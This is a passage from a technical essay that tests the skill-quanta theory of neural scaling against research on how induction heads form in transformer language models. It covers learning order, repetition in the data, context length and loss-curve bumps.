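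One could defend the theory by treating induction with a smeared key as a different quantum, because it uses a different circuit. But the two quanta would still have the same use frequency, so the theory would need another quantity to explain why they are learned at different times. Amended versions add conditional complexity, which measures how hard a skill is to learn given the skills the network already has.

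### Word pairs come first

Models also don't learn skills in order of how often they are used. Before induction heads form, models learn which tokens commonly follow which, such as "the" after "of". Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model learned this in its first stage. Olsson and colleagues' deeper models probably also learned mainly word pairs and skip-trigrams until the phase change, since their loss diverged from that of one-layer models only then.

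Other studies find this progression in a range of language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that the phases are consistent across architectures, datasets and model sizes. It also describes work by Chang and others on five training runs of a small GPT-2 model. The model's predictions first followed the frequencies of single tokens most closely, then those of pairs, and then those of longer sequences, up to at least five tokens.

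*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia 12B on artificial text generated only from the overall frequencies of word pairs. The model's predictions began to improve over the course of such a text only after 8,000 updates, long after induction heads form in Pythia. This delay is not evidence that induction develops late, because a pair that has occurred once in this text is no more likely to occur again than its overall frequency implies, so copying earlier pairs is of little use.

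In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) directly compared how a small two-layer transformer learns character pairs and induction. They generated sequences of characters using the pair frequencies in Shakespeare's works, but in each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were each always followed by the same character, chosen at random for that sequence. The model could memorise the ordinary pairs, but it needed induction to predict what followed a trigger. It learned the ordinary pairs quickly and the induction head more slowly.

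If frequency of use decided the order, models should learn induction before individual word pairs, not after them. Roughly 6% of tokens complete a repeated pair in a context of 1,024 tokens, whereas "of the", one of the most common pairs in English, makes up less than 1% of text. Under the gradient account, a pair that makes up 0.1% of text should take 60 times as many updates to learn as a skill that helps on 6%. The 6% figure overstates how often induction is needed, because some of the repeats are common pairs that a model can predict without it, but almost any individual pair is still needed far less often. The order also counts against Michaud's suggestion that induction may be the first quantum.

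Word pairs are easier to learn because a network can store each one as a direct link from the current token to the next. In the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, the strength of the link from token $i$ to token $j$ changes at a rate proportional to

$$p(i)\,\big[p(j \mid i) - \hat p(j \mid i)\big]$$

where $p(i)$ is how often token $i$ occurs, $p(j \mid i)$ is how often $j$ follows it, and $\hat p(j \mid i)$ is the model's current prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the link starts to improve at the first update. It does not have to wait for another part of the network.

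An induction head cannot form right away because its parts depend on each other. Bietti and colleagues froze the output matrix, which turns a copied character into a prediction, for the first 300 updates. The attention weights learned nothing useful during that time.

The theory could avoid the conflict by counting all word pairs as one quantum, since a table of pairs helps on almost every token and so should be learned before induction. But a quantum is supposed to be indivisible, and a network can learn one entry in the table without the others. The formula above also implies that predictions improve faster for common pairs than for rare ones. Use frequency may therefore be a good guide to the order in which a network learns word pairs, which are about equally hard to learn, but a poor guide to whether it learns a given pair before induction.

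Models may well learn rare pairs after induction. The evidence that they learn pairs first comes from average predictions, to which common pairs contribute most. But even common pairs are needed less often than induction, so learning them first contradicts an order based only on frequency of use.

### Why model size does not seem to matter

Aoyama and colleagues first included model size in their formula, but it had no significant effect on the number of updates before induction heads formed (exponent −0.003, $p$ = 0.97). Much of the apparent difference between small GPT-2 models and Pythia came from batch size and context length, which were 1,024 and 2,048 for Pythia.

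Model size could still have a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so induction heads in a model ten times as large could form up to 26% earlier or 33% later. Over the full range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the difference could approach a factor of two. All the models above 350 million parameters were from the Pythia series, whose public checkpoints around this stage are at 256, 512 and 1,000 updates, so small differences in when their induction heads formed could easily go unnoticed.

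The result still agrees with the theory in one respect. Michaud and colleagues assume that model size limits how many quanta a network can learn, while the data determine when it learns each one. If even the smallest model has room for induction, adding parameters should not change when induction heads form. One might have expected larger models to form them sooner, because Olsson and colleagues found that larger models' loss falls faster before the phase change.

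But the timing of induction head formation could be independent of model size even if frequency of use does not determine it. The training text, the batch size or the difficulty of the circuit could give the same result, provided that these factors affect small and large models equally. This result also does not test the claim that each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. Testing that would require models with at least two layers that are too small to form induction heads, and even the 3-million-parameter model of Hoogland and colleagues was large enough to form them.

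## Does more repetition in the data bring induction heads sooner?

More repetition in the training text makes induction heads stronger and more likely to form, but it is less clear that it makes them form sooner. The skill-quanta theory predicts, under both accounts of learning time, that a skill that helps on twice as many tokens will form after half as many updates. Changing the amount of repetition tests this more directly than changing the batch size or context length, because the number of tokens in each update stays the same.

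### Natural text with more and fewer repeats

Aoyama and colleagues cut web text into 64-token passages and selected passages so that a chosen share, from 30% to 100%, contained at least one repeated pair of tokens. They used short passages because almost every 1,024-token passage repeats some pair. Selecting whole passages, instead of adding or deleting words, kept the sentences natural.

No induction heads formed at 30% repetition. In the other seven runs, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply (rank correlation ρ = 0.93, p = 0.002) and reach a higher level. Induction heads also tended to form earlier with more repetition, but this trend was not statistically significant (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). For this trend, ρ would be −1 if every increase in repetition brought earlier formation and 0 if there were no trend.

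Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition changes the slope but not the formation point. Seven runs are too few to show that the formation point is unaffected. With seven runs, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The observed correlation is −0.64, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.2, so the results are compatible with both a nearly perfect trend towards earlier formation and no trend. If the true correlation were −0.64, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant correlation about seven times in ten.

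The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Raising the share from 40% to 100% should bring formation forward by a factor of 2.5, assuming that passages with repeats contain equally many on average. When the researchers repeated a run at this context length with different random seeds, the formation point varied by only about 15%, so a 2.5-fold shift should have produced a clearer ranking. They could still have missed a shift of a few million tokens. With a batch size of 16, heads form after about 21 million tokens at this context length, and the researchers saved checkpoints only every 10 million tokens around that point.

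The answer also depends on the definition of formation. Suppose the score starts to rise after 20 million tokens in two runs, by 0.01 per million tokens in the first and 0.02 in the second. By Aoyama and colleagues' definition, the heads form at the same time in both runs. By a fixed threshold like the one Aoyama and Wilcox used, say a score of 0.2, they form after 40 million tokens in the first run and 30 million in the second.

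### Giving induction tokens more weight

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the incentive to learn induction without changing the text. They used the same two-layer architecture as Hoogland and colleagues, multiplied the loss on tokens associated with induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each weight. To choose the tokens, they measured how each one influenced the attention heads of a trained model and selected the ones whose influence had the pattern typical of induction. Rare biological terms, for example, showed this pattern strongly from their second appearance in a text.

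In the gradient account, a token with double weight has the same effect as two tokens, so this experiment comes close to doubling the use frequency. As the theory predicts, higher weights made induction heads form earlier, and a weight of 0 almost entirely prevented them. However, Wang and Murfet did not estimate formation points, so their results cannot show whether doubling the weight halves the time to formation. A steeper rise from the same starting point could also account for some of the apparent speed-up.

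Higher weights also produced higher prefix-matching scores and more induction heads. Models with normal weights usually had one or sometimes two, while models with quadruple weights often had three. This fits poorly with the idea that a network has either learned a quantum or not.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added copying exercises to ordinary training text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 again. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz report "earlier" induction heads in their two smaller models, by which they mean heads in layers closer to the input. They measured the heads only at the end of training, so the experiment can't show when the heads formed.

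Two versions of the exercises allow a comparison between forward and backward copying. In the first, the second half of each exercise repeated the tokens in the same order. In the other, it repeated them in reverse, so backward copying was useful about as often as forward copying was in the first version. Despite this similar amount of practice, scores for backward copying never exceeded about 0.04 in any model, whereas scores for forward copying came close to 1 in the smaller models. Part of the difference may be due to the natural text, which also rewards forward copying. Backward-copying heads could also have formed and then disappeared as the exercises became rarer.

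### Frequency and reliability

Aoyama and colleagues also controlled repetition token by token, using two quantities. Repetition frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. "Mr Dursley drove home. Later Mr Dursley slept" has nine tokens, counting the full stop, and two of them are repeated, so the frequency is 2/9. "Dursley" follows "Mr" both times, but "slept" follows the second "Dursley" instead of "drove", so the reliability is 1/2. Multiplying the two gives 1/9, the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair. This product is the closest equivalent to the theory's use frequency.

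The researchers generated 64-token sequences from the frequencies of token pairs in web text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats, and the second half followed the chosen settings for repetition frequency and reliability. They trained 60 models on a billion tokens each, one for every combination of ten frequencies from 1% to 90% and six reliabilities from 10% to 90%.

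Induction heads formed only when both quantities were high enough. With $f$ for frequency and $r$ for reliability, the researchers fitted the best prefix-matching score at the end of training as

$$\mathrm{PS} = \sigma\big(4.299\,[\,0.472\ln f + 1.251\ln r + 2.322\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The typical error is about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting the score to 0.5 gives a boundary between success and failure:

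$$r = 0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

If 90% of tokens are reappearances, a reliability of 16% is enough. The required reliability rises to 37% when 10% of tokens are reappearances, and to 89% when 1% are. Reliability has 2.65 times as much weight as frequency in the formula, whereas the two would have equal weights if only the number of completed pairs mattered.

Induction heads form when the frequency is 10% and the reliability is 90%, but not when the two values are swapped, even though 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. With 10% reliability, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten.

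These two settings may not be as equal as they look. In the procedure that Aoyama and colleagues published for generating the text, a completed pair ends in a token that has itself appeared before, which creates another opportunity to copy. At high reliability, a single reappearance can therefore set off a long run of copying. If the researchers' code works as described, the true shares of completed pairs in the second half of the sequences are roughly these:

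| Frequency setting | Reliability setting | Intended share of completed pairs | Share under the published procedure | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 40% | yes |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 9% | no |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 4% | yes |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 3% | no |

The 10%/90% setting is then a much easier case than intended, but comparing the second and third rows becomes more important. The model that saw completed pairs on 4% of tokens formed induction heads, while the one that saw them on 9% did not. This is the opposite of what a theory that orders skills by how often they help would predict.

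The boundary does not carry over to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text, the average frequency is about 17% and the average reliability about 7%. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of 30%, so it predicts a score close to zero, yet induction heads form in natural text at this context length. A likely reason is that repetition rates vary between tokens in natural text, whereas the generated text used the same rates for every token. For example, a surname often follows the same first name throughout a story, while "the" precedes a different word nearly every time. Natural text can therefore have a low average reliability and still contain a smaller group of tokens on which copying works very well.

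### Frequency times gain

One possible repair is to rank skills by their total benefit, which is the frequency of use multiplied by the gain per use. Michaud and colleagues' equations give every quantum the same gain, but their basic idea is that networks learn the most useful quanta first. For induction, the gain can be calculated. Suppose that a model without induction gives B a probability of $q$ when A reappears, and that ideal copying changes this to the true probability, $r$. The average reduction in loss at each reappearance is

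$$G = r\ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

and the total benefit per token is $fG$. The pair statistics of the web text leave an average uncertainty of about 6.2 bits about the next token, which corresponds to a typical $q$ of $2^{-6.2}$, or 1.4%.

With this value and the frequencies from the published procedure, the total benefit is about 0.09 nats per token in the 10%/30% setting and 0.04 in the 30%/10% setting. The repair therefore explains why only the first produced induction heads, even though the two have similar numbers of completed pairs. But the 90%/10% setting produced no induction heads, although its benefit is about 0.10 nats per token, slightly more than in the 10%/30% setting.

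The repair works better if $q$ reflects what the model has already learned. In the 90%/10% setting, nearly every token in the second half has appeared before. A model that has only learned to favor tokens from the same sequence has about 32 candidates, so it gives each a probability of about 3%. Raising that to 10% helps much less, and the total benefit falls to roughly 0.05 nats, which puts the settings in the right order.

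This rescue weakens the theory because the benefit of induction is no longer a fixed property of the skill but depends on which other skills the network has. The calculation is also easy to adjust after the fact. A fair test would measure $q$ in each model shortly before induction heads could form and use it to predict the outcome.

Even the total benefit of a skill may not determine when a model learns it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models learned pattern completion faster than smaller ones on the same data distribution. The task is based on one of Michaud and colleagues' examples of a quantum, predicting the next entry in a numbered list. Every model had the same opportunities to use the skill, so the difference must come from the models.

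### Artificial text and the shape of the vocabulary

In the grid, the pair frequencies still came from real text. To find out which features of language matter, Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on wholly artificial text that varied in three ways:

- The frequencies of individual tokens followed a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution. In a Zipfian distribution, as in natural language, a few tokens are very common and most are rare.
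- The next token either depended on the current one or did not.
- Where it did, some versions also had categories, groups of tokens with similar continuations.

This gave nine kinds of text, and the researchers combined each with three repetition settings:

| Frequency and reliability | Kinds of text that produced induction heads, by prefix-matching score |
|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | none |
| 10% and 30% | only Zipfian text with both dependence and categories |
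| 90% and 90% | all six kinds with dependence between adjacent tokens, none of the three without |

By the main measure, induction heads therefore formed only when adjacent tokens were dependent. The Zipfian distribution and the categories mattered only near the boundary. Far above or below it, the amount of repetition and the dependence determined the outcome.

The results on dependence between tokens differed on other measures. When repetition frequency and reliability were both 90%, some models trained on text generated without dependence scored low on prefix matching but did well on measures of copying and recall. They may have learned to continue repeated pairs through another mechanism, which Aoyama and colleagues did not identify. Imposing repetition also created some dependence in these texts, even though the underlying process had none.

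These models are also relevant to the frequency-times-gain repair. Without dependence, the next token is much harder to guess, so copying should help more. With a uniform distribution and a reliability of 90%, the formula for $G$ gives about 8 nats per reappearance without dependence and 3.7 with it. If formation depended only on total benefit, induction heads should have formed more easily on text without dependence. The models did learn to copy by some measures, so the repair can still hold, but only if a quantum is a function that different circuits can perform.

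Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found that the shape of the data distribution matters. They trained transformers on sequences of images and labels, and tested whether the models took a label from the sequence or recalled it from training. Learning from the sequence was stronger when there were many rare classes, when the same image could have different labels in different sequences, and when the data were bursty, meaning that items appeared in clusters instead of being spread evenly. A single model learned to do both only when the data followed a skewed, Zipfian distribution.

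Raising burstiness raises both quantities in the grid, frequency and reliability. In the sequence "cat 1 dog 2 cat 1 bird 3", where words stand for images and numbers for labels, two of the eight tokens are reappearances, and one of those two has the same continuation as before. An evenly spread sequence with four different images and labels has no reappearances. Reddy later varied burstiness by degrees instead of switching it on or off, and found that a skewed distribution also matters. Both studies used few-shot classification, so they support a role for repetition but do not show how often a pair must recur in ordinary text.

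### Repetition that makes the task easier

Some experiments find that repetition brings induction heads sooner, and by a large factor. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied how models learn to attend to a few relevant positions among many. Their simplest task used a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, in which only one vector determined the answer. A simplified attention layer had to learn which vector to attend to and how to compute the answer from it.

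The loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, because these two parts depend on each other much as the parts of an induction circuit do. At first the layer spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector gets only $1/T$ of it. When Zucchet and colleagues placed $B$ copies of the relevant vector in the sequence, the length of the plateau closely followed

$$1.51\,T^{0.99}\,B^{-0.99}\,d^{0.49}$$

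Doubling the number of copies thus halved the time until the induction head formed. The theory predicts the same inverse relationship between use frequency and learning time, but use frequency did not change here, because every sequence still required the skill once. The extra copies made the relevant vector easier to find by giving it $B/T$ of the initial attention. The benefit was somewhat smaller in a standard two-layer transformer trained with the Adam optimizer, where the exponent for $B$ was −0.80.

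Zucchet and colleagues then used associative recall, a task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. The model sees a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. Repeating the relevant key within the list made learning up to four times as fast, and asking about the same two keys more often across the training data made it up to twice as fast. They measured both effects on test sequences without repetition, so the models had learned a general skill.

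With too much repetition, the models learned to choose the most frequent value in the list instead of forming induction heads. This often works when the relevant key appears at least twice, but it fails when nothing repeats. Some of the models that had overfitted in this way began to improve on the test sequences late in training.

### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts bring induction heads after fewer updates, while in associative recall longer lists delay them. For a vocabulary of $N_{\text{tokens}}$ tokens and a list of $N_{\text{pairs}}$ pairs, Zucchet and colleagues found a learning time of

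$$0.55\,N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

A list 16 times as long therefore takes about 512 times as long to learn. In natural text, increasing the context length 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, reduced the number of updates by a factor of 6.3.

Each recall sequence contains one question, however long its list of pairs, so adding pairs only makes the answer harder to find. Longer passages of natural text also provide more predictions per update and more repeats, as Aoyama and colleagues point out. As passages grow from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the average frequency rises from 17% to 46% and the average reliability from 7% to 14%.

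An experiment could separate these benefits from the disadvantage of harder retrieval by adding unrelated text to each passage without changing the number of repeated pairs or the number of predictions per update.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for the number of pairs is large because an induction circuit needs two attention patterns, and each is harder to find in a longer sequence. If they are right, the exponent reflects the circuit's structure, which how often the circuit is used does not measure.

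### Never learned, or learned later?

The grid shows which of the 60 models had induction heads after a billion tokens, but some of the others might have formed them with more training. A long delay would fit the theory better than a permanent failure, because under the theory every useful skill takes a finite time to learn.

Steep power laws make such delays plausible. With the exponent of 2.25 from associative recall, a task with eight times as many pairs takes about 108 times as long. If researchers stop every run at the same point, a delay that grows this quickly looks like a sharp boundary between success and failure.

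But the delay would have to be very large. In natural text with a context length of 64, induction heads form after the model has seen about 250,000 completed pairs. At the 90%/10% setting, the model saw about 44 million completed pairs in a billion tokens, roughly 175 times as many, and still formed no induction heads. The theory's example-count account, in which heads form after a fixed number of examples, cannot explain both results.

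Induction heads may also never form. If B is no more likely after a repeated A than the model would predict anyway, $r$ equals $q$, the gain is zero, and training never favors copying, however long it runs. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppresses induction in a similar way, by training on data in which copying cannot predict the next token. In some settings between this limit and the observed boundary, induction may help a little and form very late.

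Training the failed models for longer would help show whether they are only slow to form induction heads. If they are, the boundary should move towards lower frequency and reliability as the training budget grows, and heads should form steadily later as the settings approach the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues used the grid to test whether heads form, not when, so their results cannot answer this question.

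### When another strategy does the job

Induction can also fail to form when it would always be correct. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed a task in which a trigger token appears twice in a sequence and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In the training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger, $\ell$, always equalled the number between the first answer and the second trigger. The answer was therefore at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$, so a model could learn to look halfway back without checking which token was there.

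Whether it did so depended on how much $\ell$ varied between sequences. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with a given $\ell$, the relevant quantity is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}$$

When every sequence has the same $\ell$, $R$ is 1. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be any number from 10 to 19, $R$ is about 0.14, and if the range is 10 to 109, $R$ is about 0.04. Kawata and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns an induction head when $R$ is low enough and the positional shortcut when $R$ is high. The threshold is lower when there are more possible trigger tokens. Their proof covers a single layer that already receives the identity of the preceding token and is trained with one large step for each of two weight matrices. They saw a similar transition with ordinary training.

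Every sequence in this task contains a completed repetition, and copying is always right. Copying is therefore useful as often and as reliably as possible, whether or not an induction head forms. More varied repetition favours induction because it makes the competing strategy harder to learn.

Memorisation also competes with induction heads. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect of repeating the same training data many times. When half of their training data was repeated, two-layer attention-only models became much worse under some conditions at copying text, tested with up to 11 consecutive copies of the first paragraph of Harry Potter. They performed worst at the peak of a double descent curve, in which the loss on new text rises before it falls again. Their prefix-matching scores were also lower, particularly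 when only a small fraction of the data was repeated.

A model that has memorised a repeated document can predict "Dursley" without looking back to the earlier "Mr", so it gains less from copying, even though the document still contains the same repeated pairs. Repetition within a passage can therefore encourage the model to learn induction, while repetition of whole passages can discourage it. Counting repeated pairs in the training data does not distinguish between the two.

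## Can a single quantum improve so many tokens at once?

The skill-quanta theory explains smooth loss curves by assuming that most new skills affect too few tokens to visibly change the total loss. Yet a language model's total loss curve visibly bends when induction heads form. The theory can accommodate one drop of this size if induction is the most frequently used skill. It fits less well with the large fall in loss before the bend and with the tokens that become harder to predict once a model can copy.

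Olsson and colleagues point out that the bump is unusual. They expect most abilities that interest researchers, such as arithmetic, to be microscopic on the loss curve. In their models, the curve was convex, with the loss falling more and more slowly, except during the phase change, when the fall sped up for a while.

### Room for one large step

In the theory, the size of the first step depends on the exponent $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is small, $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is close to $1/\alpha + 0.58$, so the most used quantum has a use frequency of

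$$p_1 = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1 + 0.58\,\alpha}$$

With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, this gives 7.9%. The table shows the shares the formula implies for this quantum and some later ones. Michaud and colleagues did not measure these shares.

| Quantum | Share of tokens it helps | Training needed, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
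| 1st | 7.9% | 1 |
| 2nd | 3.7% | 2.1 |
| 3rd | 2.4% | 3.3 |
| 10th | 0.65% | 12 |
| 100th | 0.05% | 147 |

If every quantum brings the same gain per token, its share of tokens equals the fraction of the reducible loss it removes. The first quantum would then remove 7.9% of that loss, about 150 times as much as the hundredth. A single visible step therefore does not contradict the theory.

The estimate is sensitive to the exponent $\alpha$. The sizes of the token groups that Michaud and colleagues found suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.24 instead, which would raise the first share to 21%.

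### Counting the tokens that copying can predict

Several studies have counted how many tokens induction could help to predict. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) examined why transformers predict text better than convolutional language models, which combine tokens according to fixed patterns instead of searching for matches. It counted tokens that complete a pair already seen in the context, excluding pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, since a model could have memorised those. The remaining tokens made up 6.4% of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes code.

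*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* also uses the Pile, but with a broader definition. It counts every token that completes a repeated pair, however common the pair, and reports 31.7%. A still broader definition also includes pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space.

| Source | Tokens that count | Text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | all repeated pairs | web text, 64-token passages | about 1.2% |
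| Aoyama and colleagues | all repeated pairs | web text, 1,024-token passages | about 6.3% |
| Arora and colleagues | repeated pairs that are rare in training | the Pile | 6.4% |
| *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* | all repeated pairs | the Pile | 31.7% |
| *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* | repeated pairs of similar tokens | the Pile | 52.5% |

The two narrower counts on the Pile suggest that about four-fifths of repeated pairs are common ones, such as "of the". The web-text figures are rougher. They are lower than 31.7% partly because the passages are shorter, and probably also because web text is less repetitive than code.

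Use frequency includes only tokens on which a skill helps, and copying adds little on common pairs that a model already knows, so the count by Arora and colleagues is the closest match. Their 6.4% is near the predicted 7.9%, but the agreement depends on where they set the limit for how often a pair can occur. A pair that occurs 1,251 times in 10 billion tokens is still rare, and copying would help a model predict it. A higher limit would therefore be just as reasonable and would give a larger share.

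The counts also grow with context length, whereas $p_k$ in the theory is a fixed property of the data. They may grow with model size too. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copy random sequences but also perform more abstract matching. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, one such head attended to the next word's counterpart in an earlier language. Earlier layers presumably give this head information about meaning, so the same copying rule applies to more tokens than it would in a small model.

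Even the smallest count on the Pile is enough to explain why the step is visible. Arora and colleagues compared a transformer with 125 million parameters to a purely convolutional model of similar size. On the rare repeated pairs, the transformer had a loss of 0.77 nats and the convolutional model had a loss of 3.24. Averaged over all tokens, this difference of about 2.5 nats is 0.16 nats. If the hundredth quantum gave the same gain per use, it would lower the average loss by only about 0.001 nats. The comparison does not isolate the effect of induction, because the convolutional model was also 0.28 nats worse on other tokens.

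A share above 6% would also conflict with the order in which models learn. With an exponent of 0.083, the formula allows only the first quantum to be that large, so induction would have to be learned first, but models learn common word pairs before it.

### The fall before the bump

The loss falls steeply before induction heads form. If induction were the first quantum, the loss should stay flat until then, because a network without any quanta has nothing to lower it. With the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that Olsson and colleagues used, an untrained model has a loss of about 11.1 nats. Knowing which tokens tend to follow which brings the loss down to roughly 4.3 nats in the web text of Aoyama and colleagues. So most of the improvement in a training run probably comes before the bump. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, also note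 that the formation of induction heads is not the first drop in the loss curve.

A defender of the theory could reply that the scaling law needs a power law only among the rarer quanta. The derivation holds for large $n$, and changing the first few frequencies doesn't change the exponent. Word pairs could then come first and induction second. This reply is sound, but it leaves the theory unable to predict how large the first steps are, so the theory is compatible with induction producing a bump or not.

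### The missing second bump

If the power law does hold from the start and induction is the first quantum, the second step should be about half as large and come after about 2.1 times as much training. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the second step would come at around 4 billion tokens and the third at around 6 billion. Both fall well within the 10-billion-token run, but the researchers saw only one bump.

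This absence is weaker evidence for the larger models, whose snapshots are too far apart to show a second bump reliably. Even in the small models, the researchers disturbed the curve at about the right time by reducing weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights. This change, at about 5 billion tokens, slightly bent every loss curve.

A better reply for the theory is that steps this wide and this close together would blend. A rough calculation supports it. Let the fraction of quantum $k$ still missing at time $t$ be

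$$g\!\left(\frac{t}{t_k}\right) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_k)^{m}}$$

With $m = 6.3$, each step takes one doubling of training to go from 10% to 90% complete, similar to induction heads. Adding up all the steps gives the following rates of decline:

| Training time, relative to the middle of the first step | Stage | Decline in reducible loss per doubling, at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | first quantum half learned | 8.8% |
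| 1.6 | between first and second | 3.7% |
| 2.1 | second quantum half learned | 5.1% |
| 2.6 | between second and third | 4.7% |
| 3.3 | third quantum half learned | 4.6% |

The first step is clear, the second is a slight bulge, and the third is no longer visible. On an ordinary plot of loss against tokens, the curve would steepen by only about 6% at the second step before flattening again, which a reader could easily miss.

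The reply works only if the width of each step falls within a certain range. If each step took just 25% more training to complete, the rate would fall almost to zero and then rise to about 13% at the second step, making a second bump obvious. If each step took two doublings of training, even the first bump would hardly stand out. The reply can explain a single visible bump only if the later quanta form about as gradually as induction heads do, which researchers have not measured.

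Kangaslahti and colleagues provide some evidence that steps can hide in this way. They split each change in loss into contributions from different directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose contributions changed at similar times. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping by total loss revealed only the position of each digit, while their method also revealed the skill of carrying a digit. However, they define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when the slope of a curve changes most. Even a gradual curve has such a moment, so the groups are stronger evidence that examples improve together than that learning is sudden.

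*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that the ability to copy from the context surged at 15 billion tokens, although the training loss had levelled off after 5 billion. This may be a sudden step in copying itself that was not visible in the training loss. However, the test measured accuracy, which can lag behind the correct token's probability, so the underlying improvement may have been earlier and smoother.

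A bump can also be large because several skills form at the same time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that a BERT model with a visible drop in loss improved at using contexts of every length at once, while a variant with a smoother curve improved at one length after another. It adds that widely spaced checkpoints could have made the first model's improvements look simultaneous. If induction heads are only one of several skills that form in the phase change, the size of the bump overstates how often induction is useful.

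### Tokens that become harder to predict

In the additive quanta model, a new skill never makes a token harder to predict, but learning induction does make some tokens harder, such as "Potter" after "Mrs" in the Harry Potter passage. Olsson and colleagues present that passage as an illustration, not a systematic test.

Induction inevitably makes some predictions worse, because raising one token's probability lowers the total for all others. Suppose that when token A reappears, B follows it again 30% of the time, but a model without induction gives B a probability of only 1.4%. If induction corrects this to 30%, the loss falls by 3.1 nats when B follows. In the other 70% of cases it rises by 0.34 nats, assuming the other tokens all lose the same proportion of their probability. The loss falls by an average of 0.68 nats, so training favors the skill even though it makes most of these predictions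 worse.

These losses can fit the theory if every reappearance of A counts as a use of induction, whichever token comes next. The gain per use is then the average over good and bad outcomes, and the sum still works. But the use frequency becomes much larger: about 46% of tokens in the 1,024-token passages of Aoyama and colleagues have already appeared, and the formula allows at most 7.9% for any quantum. If only the successes count, the frequency stays plausible, but the theory doesn't explain the losses.

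Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much gains and losses on individual tokens cancel during training. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$ between two checkpoints, their measure of interference is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

$D$ is 0 when every token improves or stays the same, as in the additive quanta model, and 1 when improvements on some tokens are completely canceled by worsening on others. In models with 14 to 472 million parameters, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, as progress on the average loss abruptly slowed. For every nat of improvement on some tokens, others worsen by a third of a nat when $D$ is 0.5 and by about 0.9 nats when it is 0.95.

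Mircea and colleagues conclude that this interference contributes more to the slowdown than any shrinking of the changes on individual tokens. The skill-quanta theory instead attributes slow progress to the rarity of the remaining skills. Both explanations may be partly right, since random fluctuations in the weights also move losses up and down without any change in skills. Mircea and colleagues reduced this noise by comparing checkpoints a doubling of training apart, and found less interference over longer intervals. They did not examine how much of the interference comes from induction heads.

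### What removing heads shows

Olsson and colleagues also tested what individual heads contribute. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured the loss on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens each. They repeated this for every head at every snapshot of their small models, more than 50,000 removals in all.

The researchers mainly report a version of the ablation that keeps all later heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model. A previous-token head contributes by changing where the induction head attends, so removing it in this way leaves the matching step intact. An effect that needs both heads is therefore counted as the induction head's alone.

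In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the phase change to the end of training. To see whether these heads also explained the change in predictions, the researchers recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change. Removing an induction head partly reversed these changes, token by token.

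Removing most of the other heads raised the in-context learning score, but the damaged models did not become better at prediction. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or by copying. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.10 nats at the 50th token but by only 0.06 at the 500th, where there is more earlier text to copy from, the score rises by 0.04 even though both predictions are worse.

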